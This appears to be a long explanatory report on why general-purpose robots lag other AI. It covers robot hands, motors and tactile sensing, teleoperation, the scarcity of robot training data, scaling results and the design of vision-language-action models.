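Self-copying machines had to import some of their parts, including motors and bearings. Some roboticists think that even the best motors and bearings on sale are not good enough for the work people do, and that this explains the lag better than a shortage of computing power does. If they are right, a robot's body, especially its hands, would limit what it could do however good its program was.

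Robot hands have changed less than computers. The parallel-jaw gripper, whose two fingers move together and apart, dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of it. According to Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work.

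### The human hand and its rivals

The human hand has about 24 degrees of freedom and more than 30 muscles, the largest of them in the forearm. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues, 2025) cites a measured grip of 662 newtons, about the weight of 67 kilograms, for men in their late twenties at the 90th percentile. The skin of the palm and fingers contains about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip, and it grows back when damaged.

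Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DexLink Hand*, compared their own robot hand with 14 others, including these:

| Hand | Driven joints | Fingertip force | Weight | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 20 | 10 N | 4.3 kg | over $50,000 |
| ILDA | 15 | 34 N | 1.1 kg | high |
| Unitree Dex5-1 | 16 | 10 N | 1.1 kg | $4,000–6,000 |
| Leap | 16 | 5 N | 350 g | $2,000 |
| DexLink | 16 | over 6 N | 320 g | under $400 |

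The DexLink figure covers only the parts, and the hand has no touch sensors yet. An adult's pinch between thumb and fingertip exerts about 69 newtons on average, according to Communications of the ACM's *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI*. The strongest hand in the table exerts half that. An average man can lift 20 kilograms or more in each hand, according to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, compared with 9 for the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 for the Shadow.

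The SharpaWave probably comes closest to a human hand in joints and touch, with 22 driven joints and about 1,000 touch-sensing points on each fingertip. But such hands often cost more than $50,000 each, so a pair can cost more than the rest of the robot. The robotics researcher Chris Paxton (2026), in *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*, judged that the best hands now roughly matched human ones in dexterity and sensing, but not in strength, robustness or ease of manufacture. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, likewise found no hand that came close to combining all the abilities of a human one. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but none has made them durable enough for heavy use.

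A single touch sensor can already beat a human fingertip on some measures. The best sensors use a tiny camera to record how a soft gel deforms, and they can reconstruct details of 0.03 to 0.1 millimetres. People can feel two points as separate only when the points are about 3 millimetres apart. However, two common sensors of this type, the GelSight Mini and DIGIT, deliver at most 30 images a second, while some receptors in human skin respond to vibrations of 500 cycles a second. Sensing these vibrations helps people use tools. A fingertip sensor also doesn't cover the palm or the sides of the fingers.

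Problems with hands have delayed at least one well-funded company. heise online's *Optimus Bot* (2025) reports that Tesla cut its 2025 production target for the Optimus humanoid from 5,000 to 2,000, partly because of problems with the hands. According to TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly* (2025), Tesla had accumulated bodies without hands or forearms. Both accounts rely on a report in *The Information*, which cited insiders.

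But a robot may not need a copy of the human hand. The winner of the first Amazon Picking Challenge, a contest for warehouse robots, used suction, and the winner of a race for people with powered arm prostheses used a hook worked by the wearer's own body. Boston Dynamics gave its Atlas humanoid three fingers, including an opposable thumb. The company's Alberto Rodriguez claimed in Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* that Atlas could grasp "almost anything that we throw at it".

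Fabisch and colleagues reviewed 125 papers and found that simple mechanisms were good enough for turning an object within the hand. More complex hands did a wider range of tasks, which is what a general-purpose robot needs. But laboratories that buy complex hands probably also attempt more tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

### Torque, speed and heat

A robot hand has no room for bigger motors, so engineers use gears to make it stronger. A small electric motor spins fast but produces little torque, or twisting force. A gearbox with a ratio of *N* multiplies the torque by *N* and divides the speed by *N*, ignoring friction. Suppose a finger motor produces 0.02 newton-metres at 6,000 turns a minute. With a ratio of 100, it produces 2 newton-metres at 60 turns a minute, enough to press with 25 newtons at the end of an 8-centimetre finger.

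The gearbox makes the finger hard to push back. Anything that pushes on it has to spin the motor as well, and the gearbox multiplies the motor's inertia by *N*², or 10,000 in this example. If the finger hits a cupboard door, it acts like a much heavier object, and the gear teeth absorb the impact. Friction in the gears also keeps light contacts from reaching the motor. With a ratio of 6, the inertia is multiplied by only 36, and the motor current gives a good estimate of the force on the joint. Engineers call this quasi-direct drive. It works well in legs, but to press with the same 25 newtons, the finger would need a motor with almost 17 times the torque.

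Designers have two main ways around this. They can put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, as human muscles pull on tendons, but cables stretch, rub and break. Or they can put very small motors in the hand and accept high gearing. The DexLink uses worm gears, which lock when the motor stops. It can therefore hold more than 10 kilograms without using power, although each finger pushes with little more than 6 newtons. A hand's advertised payload may be the weight it can hold, which is a poor guide to how hard it can squeeze.

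Heat sets another limit. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces about four times the heat. A motor holding up a heavy pan has to draw current the whole time unless its gears lock, so it may overheat without moving anything. Fabisch and colleagues put the power of muscle at about 500 watts per kilogram and that of DC motors at 100. Hydraulic actuators reach 2,000, but they tend to be bulky or hard to maintain.

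Batteries add to the weight. A humanoid that used 500 watts on average would need 4,000 watt-hours for an eight-hour shift. If its battery stored 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the robot would have to carry 20 kilograms of battery, and carrying it would use more power. Robohub's *Why making robots is still hard* gives the battery life of an earlier Atlas as less than an hour. A robot can stop to recharge or swap batteries, so this limit makes a shift more expensive but not impossible. A wheeled robot can carry more weight, but it can't climb stairs or step over toys.

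These problems can occur together. Tom's Hardware repeated a report from the trade publication *DigiTimes* that Tesla had stopped buying parts for Optimus because of overheating joint motors, short-lived transmissions and weak batteries.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

In June 2015, some of the world's most advanced humanoid robots competed in the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California. The contest was a response to the Fukushima nuclear accident, where robots had been of little help at first. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, get past rubble and climb stairs. Human operators sent commands from out of sight, over a connection that the organisers deliberately made unreliable.

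Only three teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took about 44 minutes, the runner-up about 50 and the third team about 55. Many robots fell over, some while opening the door or getting out of the vehicle, and most needed people to pick them up. KAIST's robot lowered its risk of falling by kneeling and rolling on wheels. None of the 25 teams that Fabisch and colleagues counted used a human-like hand with a motor for every joint, and 15 used simpler hands with three or four fingers.

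The robots' bodies and control systems were both weak. Operators supplied much of the judgment, but nobody can balance a robot over a slow connection, so the robot had to balance itself. Its program used simplified equations to predict how its body would move. When a foot slipped in a way the equations did not cover, the heavy robot fell and could break.

Legs have improved greatly since then, and Atlas can now breakdance. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) credits two changes. From about 2016, quasi-direct-drive electric motors, which Sangbae Kim had pioneered in MIT's Cheetah robots, began to replace heavy hydraulics. Researchers also stopped writing equations for each movement and instead trained neural networks by trial and error in simulation.

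Kim said that researchers had tried trial-and-error learning earlier, but with conventional motors "the robot just breaks" when it makes a mistake. This is good evidence that the body held robots back, because a method that already existed became useful once the motors improved. However, faster chips and better simulators arrived in the same years, so the progress can't be attributed to motors alone.

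Legged robots still can't go everywhere people go. Quanta Magazine asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics whether the company's Digit robot could handle any stairs or doorway. "Not reliably," he said. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, gave much the same answer about Atlas.

### Working with numb fingers

Researchers in Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took seven seconds. They then anaesthetised her fingertips. She failed several times to pick up a match from the box, and then could not pick up one that had fallen on the table. She eventually lit one, but it took about four times as long. She could still see her hand and had feeling in the rest of it.

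A more careful experiment found a milder effect. Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025), in *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, numbed the thumb and first two fingers of 11 people, who then moved small metal pegs between a tray and holes only half a millimetre wider than the pegs. Everyone finished the task but took significantly longer and used different amounts of force. Six of them also received salt-water injections, which did not have the same effect.

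The participants made up for the lost feeling by watching their hands. In the first group of five, people's eyes normally led their hands by about 159 milliseconds as they placed pegs. With numb fingers, the lead fell to 73 milliseconds. They watched the numb hand more closely even when it was empty.

Numbing the digits hardly affects some tasks. In *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, people with numbed digits lifted a heavier object, weighing 665 grams, without dropping it and gripped it about as hard as before. Feeling elsewhere in the hand and forearm may have helped them.

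These experiments show that people depend on touch for fast, delicate work, but they don't prove that a robot must. The participants had spent their lives learning to use their fingertips and then lost feeling in them within minutes. A robot that had never had touch might learn other methods, such as watching the object from a camera in its palm. But a camera can't see the parts of an object that the fingers cover, and it measures force poorly.

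Force matters because a small error in position can cause a large error in force. Suppose an arm is putting a glass on a table and misjudges the table's height by 5 millimetres. If the arm resists like a spring with a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, it presses down with 20,000 × 0.005 = 100 newtons, which may break the glass. With a stiffness of 400 newtons per metre, it presses down with only 2 newtons.

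Engineers have known for more than 40 years how to program an arm to behave like a soft spring, but the classical methods need a lot of information about the task in advance. Many of today's learned policies mostly control positions. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that robots can avoid some of the problems this causes by moving slowly. This is partly why Atlas handles car parts very slowly even though it can dance quickly.

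### Brooks's case against learning from video

Brooks's 2025 essay starts from the business case for humanoids, whose makers say they could take over manual jobs without anyone redesigning the workplace. That would require close to human dexterity, which Figure AI and Tesla planned to teach their robots mainly with videos of people doing chores. They hoped to repeat the success of neural networks in speech, images and language, where learning from huge amounts of data beat hand-written rules.

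Brooks replied that in all three fields engineers had first found a good way to capture and prepare the data. Speech systems, for example, usually learn from sound that software has already cut into overlapping pieces of about 25 milliseconds and separated by frequency. These methods grew out of the work of telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of the signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. A video of someone lighting a match shows how the fingers move, but not how hard they press or when the match begins to slip.

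Brooks also suspected that companies were teaching robots the wrong thing. A typical policy turns the latest sensor readings directly into the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. For example, someone who touches a wallet while feeling for keys in a bag knows what to do next. Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

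The comparison with language also weakens the argument of Brooks, who admits that researchers had long expected machines to need experience of the world before they could use language well. Language models became fluent without that experience. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, said her team had been surprised by how much robots could do with vision alone. But language models were trained on huge amounts of text from the internet, and no comparable collection of data exists for touch.

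The essay makes a much stronger case against training on video alone than against humanoids in general, because researchers can add sensors or collect other kinds of data. Agrawal's group built a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers drive the robot's fingers and feel resistance at the joints when the robot touches something, while touch sensors on the robot hand record the contact. Brooks called this a step beyond video, though still far from capturing human touch.

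Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment. Some of his critics have the opposite interest. In a Deccan Herald profile of Brooks, Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, said that general-purpose robots could be valuable without human-level dexterity. That is probably true of moving boxes, but a robot limited to that task is not general-purpose.

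### A person at the controls

Teleoperation directly tests whether the body is the obstacle. If a person can clean a room by controlling a robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough to clean that room, and the missing part is a program to replace the person. Videos from about 2008 show PR1, a two-armed robot on wheels built at Stanford, tidying a living room under a person's control. Such videos show that a task is possible, but not how often the robot fails at it. Newman warns that viewers of any robot demonstration may be seeing the one success in 100 attempts.

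Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that "the hardware is exceptional, and if you're blaming [it], you're making excuses." In an online discussion, *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, one participant went further, arguing that if a cheap program could drive existing robots as well as a practised person can, the robots would be so profitable for manufacturers that there would be billions of them within a few years. Others answered that affordable robots are slow and fragile, and that people are still cheaper for many jobs.

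Slowness is a serious weakness. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried 1X's $20,000 home robot, NEO, in 2025 with a 1X employee controlling it, the robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, which a person does in a few seconds. The body could do the job, but paying someone to control it at that speed would make little sense.

Some of the slowness comes from the controls. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, says drivers usually lack feedback about forces at the robot's wrists, fine control of its fingers and any sense of touch. He guesses from videos that the usual precision is 1 to 3 centimetres. That is enough to fold a towel, because a driver can see the cloth and needs only to pinch, lift and let go.

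So when a driver succeeds in the teleoperation test, the robot's body is good enough for that task and the task doesn't need fine touch, but a driver's failure doesn't prove that the body is inadequate. *In good hands* (2024) gives the examples of steadying a slipping package and stopping a knife just before it cuts into the table, which can require a response within milliseconds. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, and the connection adds to the delay. A robot with suitable sensors and its own program could respond much faster.

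### Which chores need a better body

Control is the main thing robots lack for tidying a room, folding towels or slowly loading a dishwasher. People have already done these jobs by operating robots with crude hands, relying mostly on sight. Figure AI's robot now does more than half of its household tasks in unfamiliar homes without a human operator, which also suggests that robot bodies are good enough for a fair amount of housework.

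The body explanation is much better for work that depends on feel, strength or endurance. Finding keys at the bottom of a bag requires touch, because neither a camera nor a person driving the robot can see them. Gripping a stuck jar lid takes more force than most robot fingers have, and doing heavy work for a whole shift would strain the motors, gears and battery. Holson has proposed challenges that any eight-year-old could meet, such as hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fastening a button on it, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. A robot would need better hands and better control to meet them all.

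Paxton expects good, dexterous hands to be available for a few thousand dollars within five years, although they will also have to last. Newman lists hands first among the difficulties, followed by seeing, planning and understanding what the owner wants. Even with perfect hands, a robot would have to decide where to grip an unfamiliar object, in what order to pick up the things on the living-room floor, and what to do when a child runs into the kitchen.

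## The search for training data, 2015 to 2026

A robot that can fold towels when a person steers it remotely needs a program to fold them on its own. Until the 2010s, roboticists mostly wrote such programs by hand. After neural networks transformed image recognition in 2012, many researchers hoped that robots could learn from examples too, and they began to blame slow progress on a lack of data.

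Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that somebody has to run a robot or a simulator to record a robot's movements, contacts, failures and recoveries. The internet has thousands of omelette recipes but almost no measurements of how hard a cook taps an egg on the bowl.

### Rooms full of arms

Researchers first tried letting robots produce their own training examples. In 2015 Lerrel Pinto and Abhinav Gupta at Carnegie Mellon University had a robot try to grasp objects 50,000 times over 700 hours. Google then put up to 14 arms side by side, each facing a bin of household objects. The arms made about 800,000 grasp attempts in some 3,000 hours of practice.

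Each arm took pictures, moved its gripper, closed it and checked whether it was holding anything. A neural network learned from these records to estimate how likely a proposed movement was to end in a successful grasp. The arm could then compare many possible movements, start on the best one and repeat the comparison as it got closer. In QT-Opt, a later Google project (2018), seven arms made 580,000 attempts, and the resulting policy picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time.

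Grasping from a bin is unusually easy to practise because the arm can detect whether it has succeeded, then drop the object back in for the next attempt. Most chores, like loading a dishwasher, need a person to check and reset each attempt. So the arm farms worked for picking things up but were not an affordable way to teach a robot thousands of other skills.

### OpenAI's simulated hand

In a simulator, a program can reset each attempt, and thousands of copies of a robot can practise at once, faster than real time. OpenAI used this method to teach a Shadow robot hand to turn a block in its fingers (2018) and then to solve a Rubik's cube (2019). For the cube, an ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network learned to move the fingers.

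Because its simulator did not match the real hand exactly, OpenAI randomly varied the simulated friction, the size of the cube and many other properties, so that the real hand would be one more variation. Whenever the policy performed well across the current range, the program widened the range. After about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the real hand solved cubes that needed 15 turns in 60% of attempts, and the hardest scrambles, which needed 26 turns, in 20%.

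In 2021 OpenAI confirmed that it had closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, explained that the company made fast progress where it had plenty of data, and that robotics had too little. The company's robot hand had practiced for 13,000 years in simulation, but only with one toy, and the simulation did not quite match the real world.

### Why simulation suited walking better

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a physical robot. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that the gap is so large for manipulation because contacts between edges and surfaces change, materials bend slightly, and friction depends on microscopic bumps. These effects are all very hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot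 drop a glass of water.

Suppose a gripper holds a 300-gram glass between two fingertips. Friction has to support its weight, about 3 newtons. If the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.5, a squeeze of 3.5 newtons can support 2 × 0.5 × 3.5 = 3.5 newtons, enough to hold the glass. But if the real glass is wet and the coefficient is 0.3, the same squeeze can support only 2.1 newtons, and the glass falls. A policy that learned to squeeze everything harder would crush paper cups.

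Walking is more forgiving because it depends mostly on the robot's own body, which its makers can measure, and on ground that is usually firm. A robot that slips a little can often recover with its next step. Goldberg reports that simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips.

Training in simulation also works for some handling tasks, if the objects are simple enough. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, trained a machine in simulation to stack parcels on pallets. Goldberg says in Automated's *Solving Robotics' Hardest Problems* (2025) that the machine left 30% less empty space than a competing commercial system. Boxes are mostly stiff and have flat sides, which makes them much easier to simulate than a half-empty cracker packet.

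### Demonstrations and pooled data

A more direct method is to record people operating robots. Each demonstration pairs camera images with the positions of the robot's motors, and a policy learns to produce similar movements from similar images. Google used 13 robots over 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstrations for its RT-1 policy (2022). Physical Intelligence, founded in 2024, recorded about 10,000 hours for its first large policy, π0.

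Demonstrations show a robot how to do a task it would probably never discover by trial and error, but they are slow to make. As Goldberg put it in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), eight hours of work produces only eight more hours of data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements, reports 20,000 hours of data for LingBot-VLA, a recent system. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, which sells training data, collected more than 100,000 hours in a year.

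Researchers also pooled their data. According to Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, the Open X-Embodiment collection (2023) combined 60 datasets from dozens of laboratories, with about a million recordings from 22 types of robot. Policies trained on the pooled data did better on average than those some of the laboratories had trained on only their own data, so a robot could learn something from recordings of robots with different bodies.

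A million recordings can add up to relatively few hours. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) used nine datasets from the pool, including the one from QT-Opt, with a total of 2.4 million episodes but only 2,677 hours. The average episode lasted four seconds, about long enough for one grasp. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that Open X-Embodiment contains about 1/200,000 as many tokens (the small units into which models divide their data) as the text used for large language models. It adds that most robot datasets leave out touch, which Brooks considers essential for dexterity.

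### Video of people working

People already do the tasks a general-purpose robot would have to learn, and many film themselves doing them. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. But flat video does not show exactly where the fingers are in three dimensions, and hands often hide the objects they hold.

Researchers have therefore turned to video from head-worn cameras, often combined with hand tracking. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, started with about 104,000 hours of such video and kept 50,000. They discarded clips in which the hands were out of view, the estimated movements jumped about, or little was happening. They then reduced each moment to 16 numbers, eight for each hand: three for its position, four for its orientation and one for the distance between the thumb and index fingertip.

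Those 16 numbers are easy to transfer to a robot with two grippers, but they leave out the other three fingers and, like ordinary video, contain no measurement of force.

The start-up Generalist gets around part of this problem by recording people as they do manual work. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes its "data hands", wearable pincers that record small movements and images. Wearers have to do the job roughly as a robot with a gripper would. They can also feel what they are doing and work at a natural speed, which is difficult in teleoperation.

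| Collection | What it records | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot World | Two-armed and humanoid robots | 2,734 |
| Physical Intelligence, for π0 | Teleoperated robots | about 10,000 |
| Open-HumanWAM | People with head-mounted cameras | 50,000 |
| Ambi Robotics | Robots sorting parcels | 200,000 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | People, mostly with wearable devices | over 500,000 |
| Dyna-2 | People with head-mounted cameras | 1 million |

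### The 100,000-year data gap

In 2025 Goldberg estimated how far robot data lagged behind the data used for language models. He borrowed the method from Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, who suggested measuring both in hours:

1. A person takes about two hours to read a book. At that rate, reading what a large model such as Alibaba's Qwen learned from would take 1.2 billion hours.
2. Goldberg counts 10,000 hours as a year, so this is 120,000 years, which he rounds to 100,000.
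3. Physical Intelligence's 10,000 hours of robot data make one year.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In *The Scale of Robot Training*, Sawtell-Rickson (2026) assumed 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute, and got 100 million hours, or 20,000 years of 5,000 hours each. In hours, the two estimates differ by a factor of 12. Wing quotes Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, who compared his company's data with the datasets for models that handle both images and text, and estimated that those datasets were only 10 to 100 times larger.

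Goldberg's headline figure also depends on collecting only one year of data per year. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each recording 20 hours a day, would produce 73 million hours a year (10,000 × 20 × 365). At that rate, it would collect a hundred thousand calendar years of data, or 876 million hours, in about 12 years, and the full 1.2 billion hours in a little over 16.

*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* makes a more optimistic estimate. It sets a target of 2 trillion tokens, about what Meta's Llama 2 was trained on, and assumes that a robot records ten useful tokens a second. One robot working nonstop would need more than 6,000 years, or 70,000 allowing for wasted time. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 70 years. If simulation and human video each cut that tenfold, the time would fall to 0.7 years, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars. But nobody knows whether the two reductions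 multiply, and if the hard part is the contact between gripper and object, simulation and video may both fail to provide data on it.

Comparing text with motion in hours understates the gap between them. A gripper approaching a cup for one second may produce 30 nearly identical pictures, which give a policy much less information than 30 words of text. But a robot does not have to learn everything from its own recordings, because its policy can start from a model already trained to recognise cups and predict what people do with them. A ten-year-old can clear a table after only about 50,000 waking hours. Children start with a body and brain shaped by evolution, but their example suggests that better learning methods could replace a great deal of data.

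Goldberg called the comparison "somewhat naive" when he explained it to Automated, and said he did not expect the wait to be 100,000 years, but he doubts that general-purpose humanoids will arrive within ten years. His estimate is evidence that robot data was scarce in 2025, but it doesn't show when such robots will arrive. By April 2026 Generalist had 50 years of data by Goldberg's measure, although the recordings were of people rather than robots.

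### What more data buys

Enough data now exists to test whether more of it helps. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes a policy trained on 270,000 hours of data, with 10,000 more added each week. The company trained versions of the policy on different amounts of data, adapted each to 16 sets of tasks, and measured how far the predicted movements were from the recorded ones. The error followed a power law, L(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^α, where *D* is the amount of data and *D*c and α are constants fitted to the results.

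Progress that follows a power law is predictable, but it can require far more data for each improvement. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth, and halving it would take about 1,000 times as much. Network size also mattered, as versions with 1 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) soon stopped improving, while those with 6 or 7 billion continued. Earlier researchers with small networks could have wrongly concluded that more data was useless.

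Real robots improved as well. On simple jobs such as folding boxes, Generalist reports average success rates of 19% for a policy that learned only the job itself, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for its successor, GEN-1. Each job needed about one hour of robot data. The first jump is better evidence for the value of large datasets, because the 19% came from the same network without the earlier training. GEN-1 had nearly twice as much data as GEN-0 but also used new training methods, so data alone can't explain the second jump.

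An hour of practice for each job is still too much for a robot that has to cope with whatever it finds in a kitchen. According to Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, GEN-1.5 reduced this in August 2026 to a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds for some tasks. A demonstration that short can only show the robot which of its existing skills to use, so the robot must have learned skills such as grasping in earlier training.

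Ma and colleagues reported more sobering results. They trained a policy on 14,600 hours of robot data and tested it on 20 real tasks it had not practiced. It succeeded 20.0% of the time. Adding 45,900 hours of human video raised this to 30.5%. This roughly quadrupled the data, so each doubling added about five percentage points. If that continued, reaching 90% would take almost 12 more doublings, for a total of nearly 200 million hours. Two measurements are far too few for a forecast, but they show why a steady trend does not guarantee a useful robot soon.

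The same kind of video helped much more when combined with practice. The team trained policies on four tasks, then tested them with a different tablecloth and lighting. The policies succeeded 2.5% of the time without the human video and 67.5% of the time with 50,000 hours of it.

More computing power can also make the same recordings more useful. Zholus and colleagues studied world models, which predict what a robot's cameras will see after a given movement. A robot can use such a model to compare several sequences of movements and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. They trained networks of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets, which contained only 6,692 hours of robot action. Prediction errors fell smoothly as computing power increased, towards a minimum that more computing power would not lower, and robots using the better models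 succeeded more often. Networks with at least 2 billion parameters learned to keep the gripper closed after picking something up, while smaller ones often opened it by accident.

### Variety or volume

Ten thousand hours of robot training data are more useful if they come from many homes than from a few. Suppose one home in 1,000 has an awkward kind of tap. A company that records 1,000 hours in each of 10 homes has about a 1% chance of seeing that tap, but if it records one hour in each of 10,000 homes, it is almost certain to see it.

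Felix and Yanase (2026) argue in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* that the volume of data makes a robot reliable in the situations the data covers, while its variety determines which situations those are. They expect a few paid teams to keep recording the tasks they can think of, which closes gaps slowly, whereas each new independent contributor brings a different home or job. They recommend that thousands of developers collect data on the same cheap robot, which their own company is building. They have proposed a test but have not yet run it.

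Ma and colleagues found that success rose faster when they added new tasks and places along with more hours of data than when they added hours alone. Generalist also concluded that the quality and diversity of data matter more than its volume. However, when it compared eight training datasets, prediction errors on dexterous tasks differed by less than 5%, so the choice among them made little difference.

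Variety in the training data matters because robots still transfer their skills poorly to new tasks and settings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls this the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations show a robot doing a task it has practised in the same setting. Epoch AI recommends assuming that a skill will not transfer unless someone has shown that it does.

### Robots that pay for their own data

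Goldberg proposes selling robots that do one job well and record data as they work. A purely learned policy may not be reliable enough to sell at first, so he would combine learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering": geometry, physics and modules that engineers can test and repair one at a time.

Ambi started with a neural network that could pick up more than 90% of parcels, which was good enough for customers to buy the machines. A few times an hour, a machine drops a parcel and a person helps. Over four years, the machines sorted 100 million parcels and recorded 200,000 hours of data, according to MIT LIDS. Ambi used only 1% of that data to train a new model, which picked more accurately than the old one trained in simulation. Goldberg sees the same cycle in Waymo's driverless taxis. He expects robots to move from warehouses to factories, then hospitals, then homes.

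The main advantage of Goldberg's route over paying people to make demonstrations is that customers cover the cost, but the data it produces lacks variety. Robots can learn a lot about handling parcels from a hundred million of them, and Ambi's next product, the stacking machine, also handles parcels. Neither Ambi nor Waymo has shown that such data helps a robot with laundry. Goldberg's route may therefore produce many profitable specialised robots well before a general-purpose one.

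Roboticists disagree about how much engineering they will need in the long run. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a debate in Atlanta in May 2025 over whether "data will solve robotics and automation". Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually beat conventional engineering, but he thinks engineering will get robots into useful work sooner.

### Checking Barnett's predictions

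Soon after ChatGPT appeared, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett listed four possible reasons why robots had fallen behind other kinds of AI, along with the predictions that followed from each. Most of these predictions can now be checked.

| Possible reason | Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators are inaccurate | The best robots rely on real data more than on simulation | Right for handling, wrong for walking |
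| Good simulation needs too much computing | Impressive robots have to wait for cheap simulation of things like cloth and liquids | Wrong for cloth |
| Robot bodies are inadequate | Impressive results have to wait for much better hardware, perhaps with 100 degrees of freedom | Mostly wrong for simple handling |
| Few people have tried training at large scale | Training runs grow first, and impressive results follow | Right so far |
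| Few people have tried training at large scale | Real data then becomes much less important, and hand-engineered methods soon become obsolete | Mostly wrong so far |

GEN-1 is the clearest evidence against the second and third reasons. It folded T-shirts 86 times in a row using simple grippers, and Generalist trained it without a large simulation dataset. But this result is weak evidence about jobs that need strength or a fine sense of touch, and better motors did help legged robots.

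Barnett's scaling explanation has held up better than the others, but only half of it fits the evidence. Large training runs came before the recent improvements. But companies now want more real recordings than ever, and Waymo and Ambi still depend on conventional engineering. Hand-written control has declined mainly in walking, where simulation can replace most of the real data.

One reply to Barnett suggested a reason that none of the four covers. ChatGPT and image generators could become popular despite frequent mistakes because a person checked everything they produced. A robot is most useful when nobody has to watch it, but one that succeeds 99% of the time still ruins one box in every hundred.

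## Robot foundation models and what they can do, 2022 to 2026

Companies collected most of this data to train robot foundation models, which are large policies that learn many tasks, often from many kinds of robot. Engineers can use them directly or adapt them to new jobs. Most are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to systems of 2018 to 2021, in which neural networks recognised objects and interpreted requests but a hand-engineered program still moved the robot. VLAs use neural networks for nearly all of these steps.

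### From an instruction to a movement

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, is a good example because the company published its design. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a network with about 5 billion parameters. Suppose someone tells the robot to peel some vegetables:

1. Cameras in front of the robot and on each wrist take pictures. A vision encoder turns these, along with pictures from the last few seconds, into tokens, which here are lists of numbers that the network can process together with words.
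2. A planning network looks at the scene and chooses the next small step, "pick up the peeler".
3. An image generator can draw what the cameras should see after that step, with the gripper closed around the peeler. It draws a new picture whenever the step changes, or after four seconds.
4. The main vision-language network, with 4 billion parameters, combines all this with the positions of the robot's joints. It started as Google's Gemma 3, so it had already learned from images and text what a peeler looks like.
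5. A smaller network called the action expert, with 860 million parameters, reads the main network's internal activity and produces a "chunk" of 50 movements. For a robot that takes 50 commands a second, that is one second of motion.
6. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements while the networks prepare another chunk from newer pictures. A simple controller turns each target position into motor commands.

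The instruction also includes labels, such as "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false." Speed is the length of the whole task in steps, and 8,000 steps take 160 seconds. Before training, people score the recordings from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, which lets the policy learn from a clumsy recording without copying its clumsiness. In use, the robot is always told to aim for quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested the labels on laundry by training policies on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their recordings, and on all of them. Policies trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, while the extra recordings could make policies trained without labels worse.

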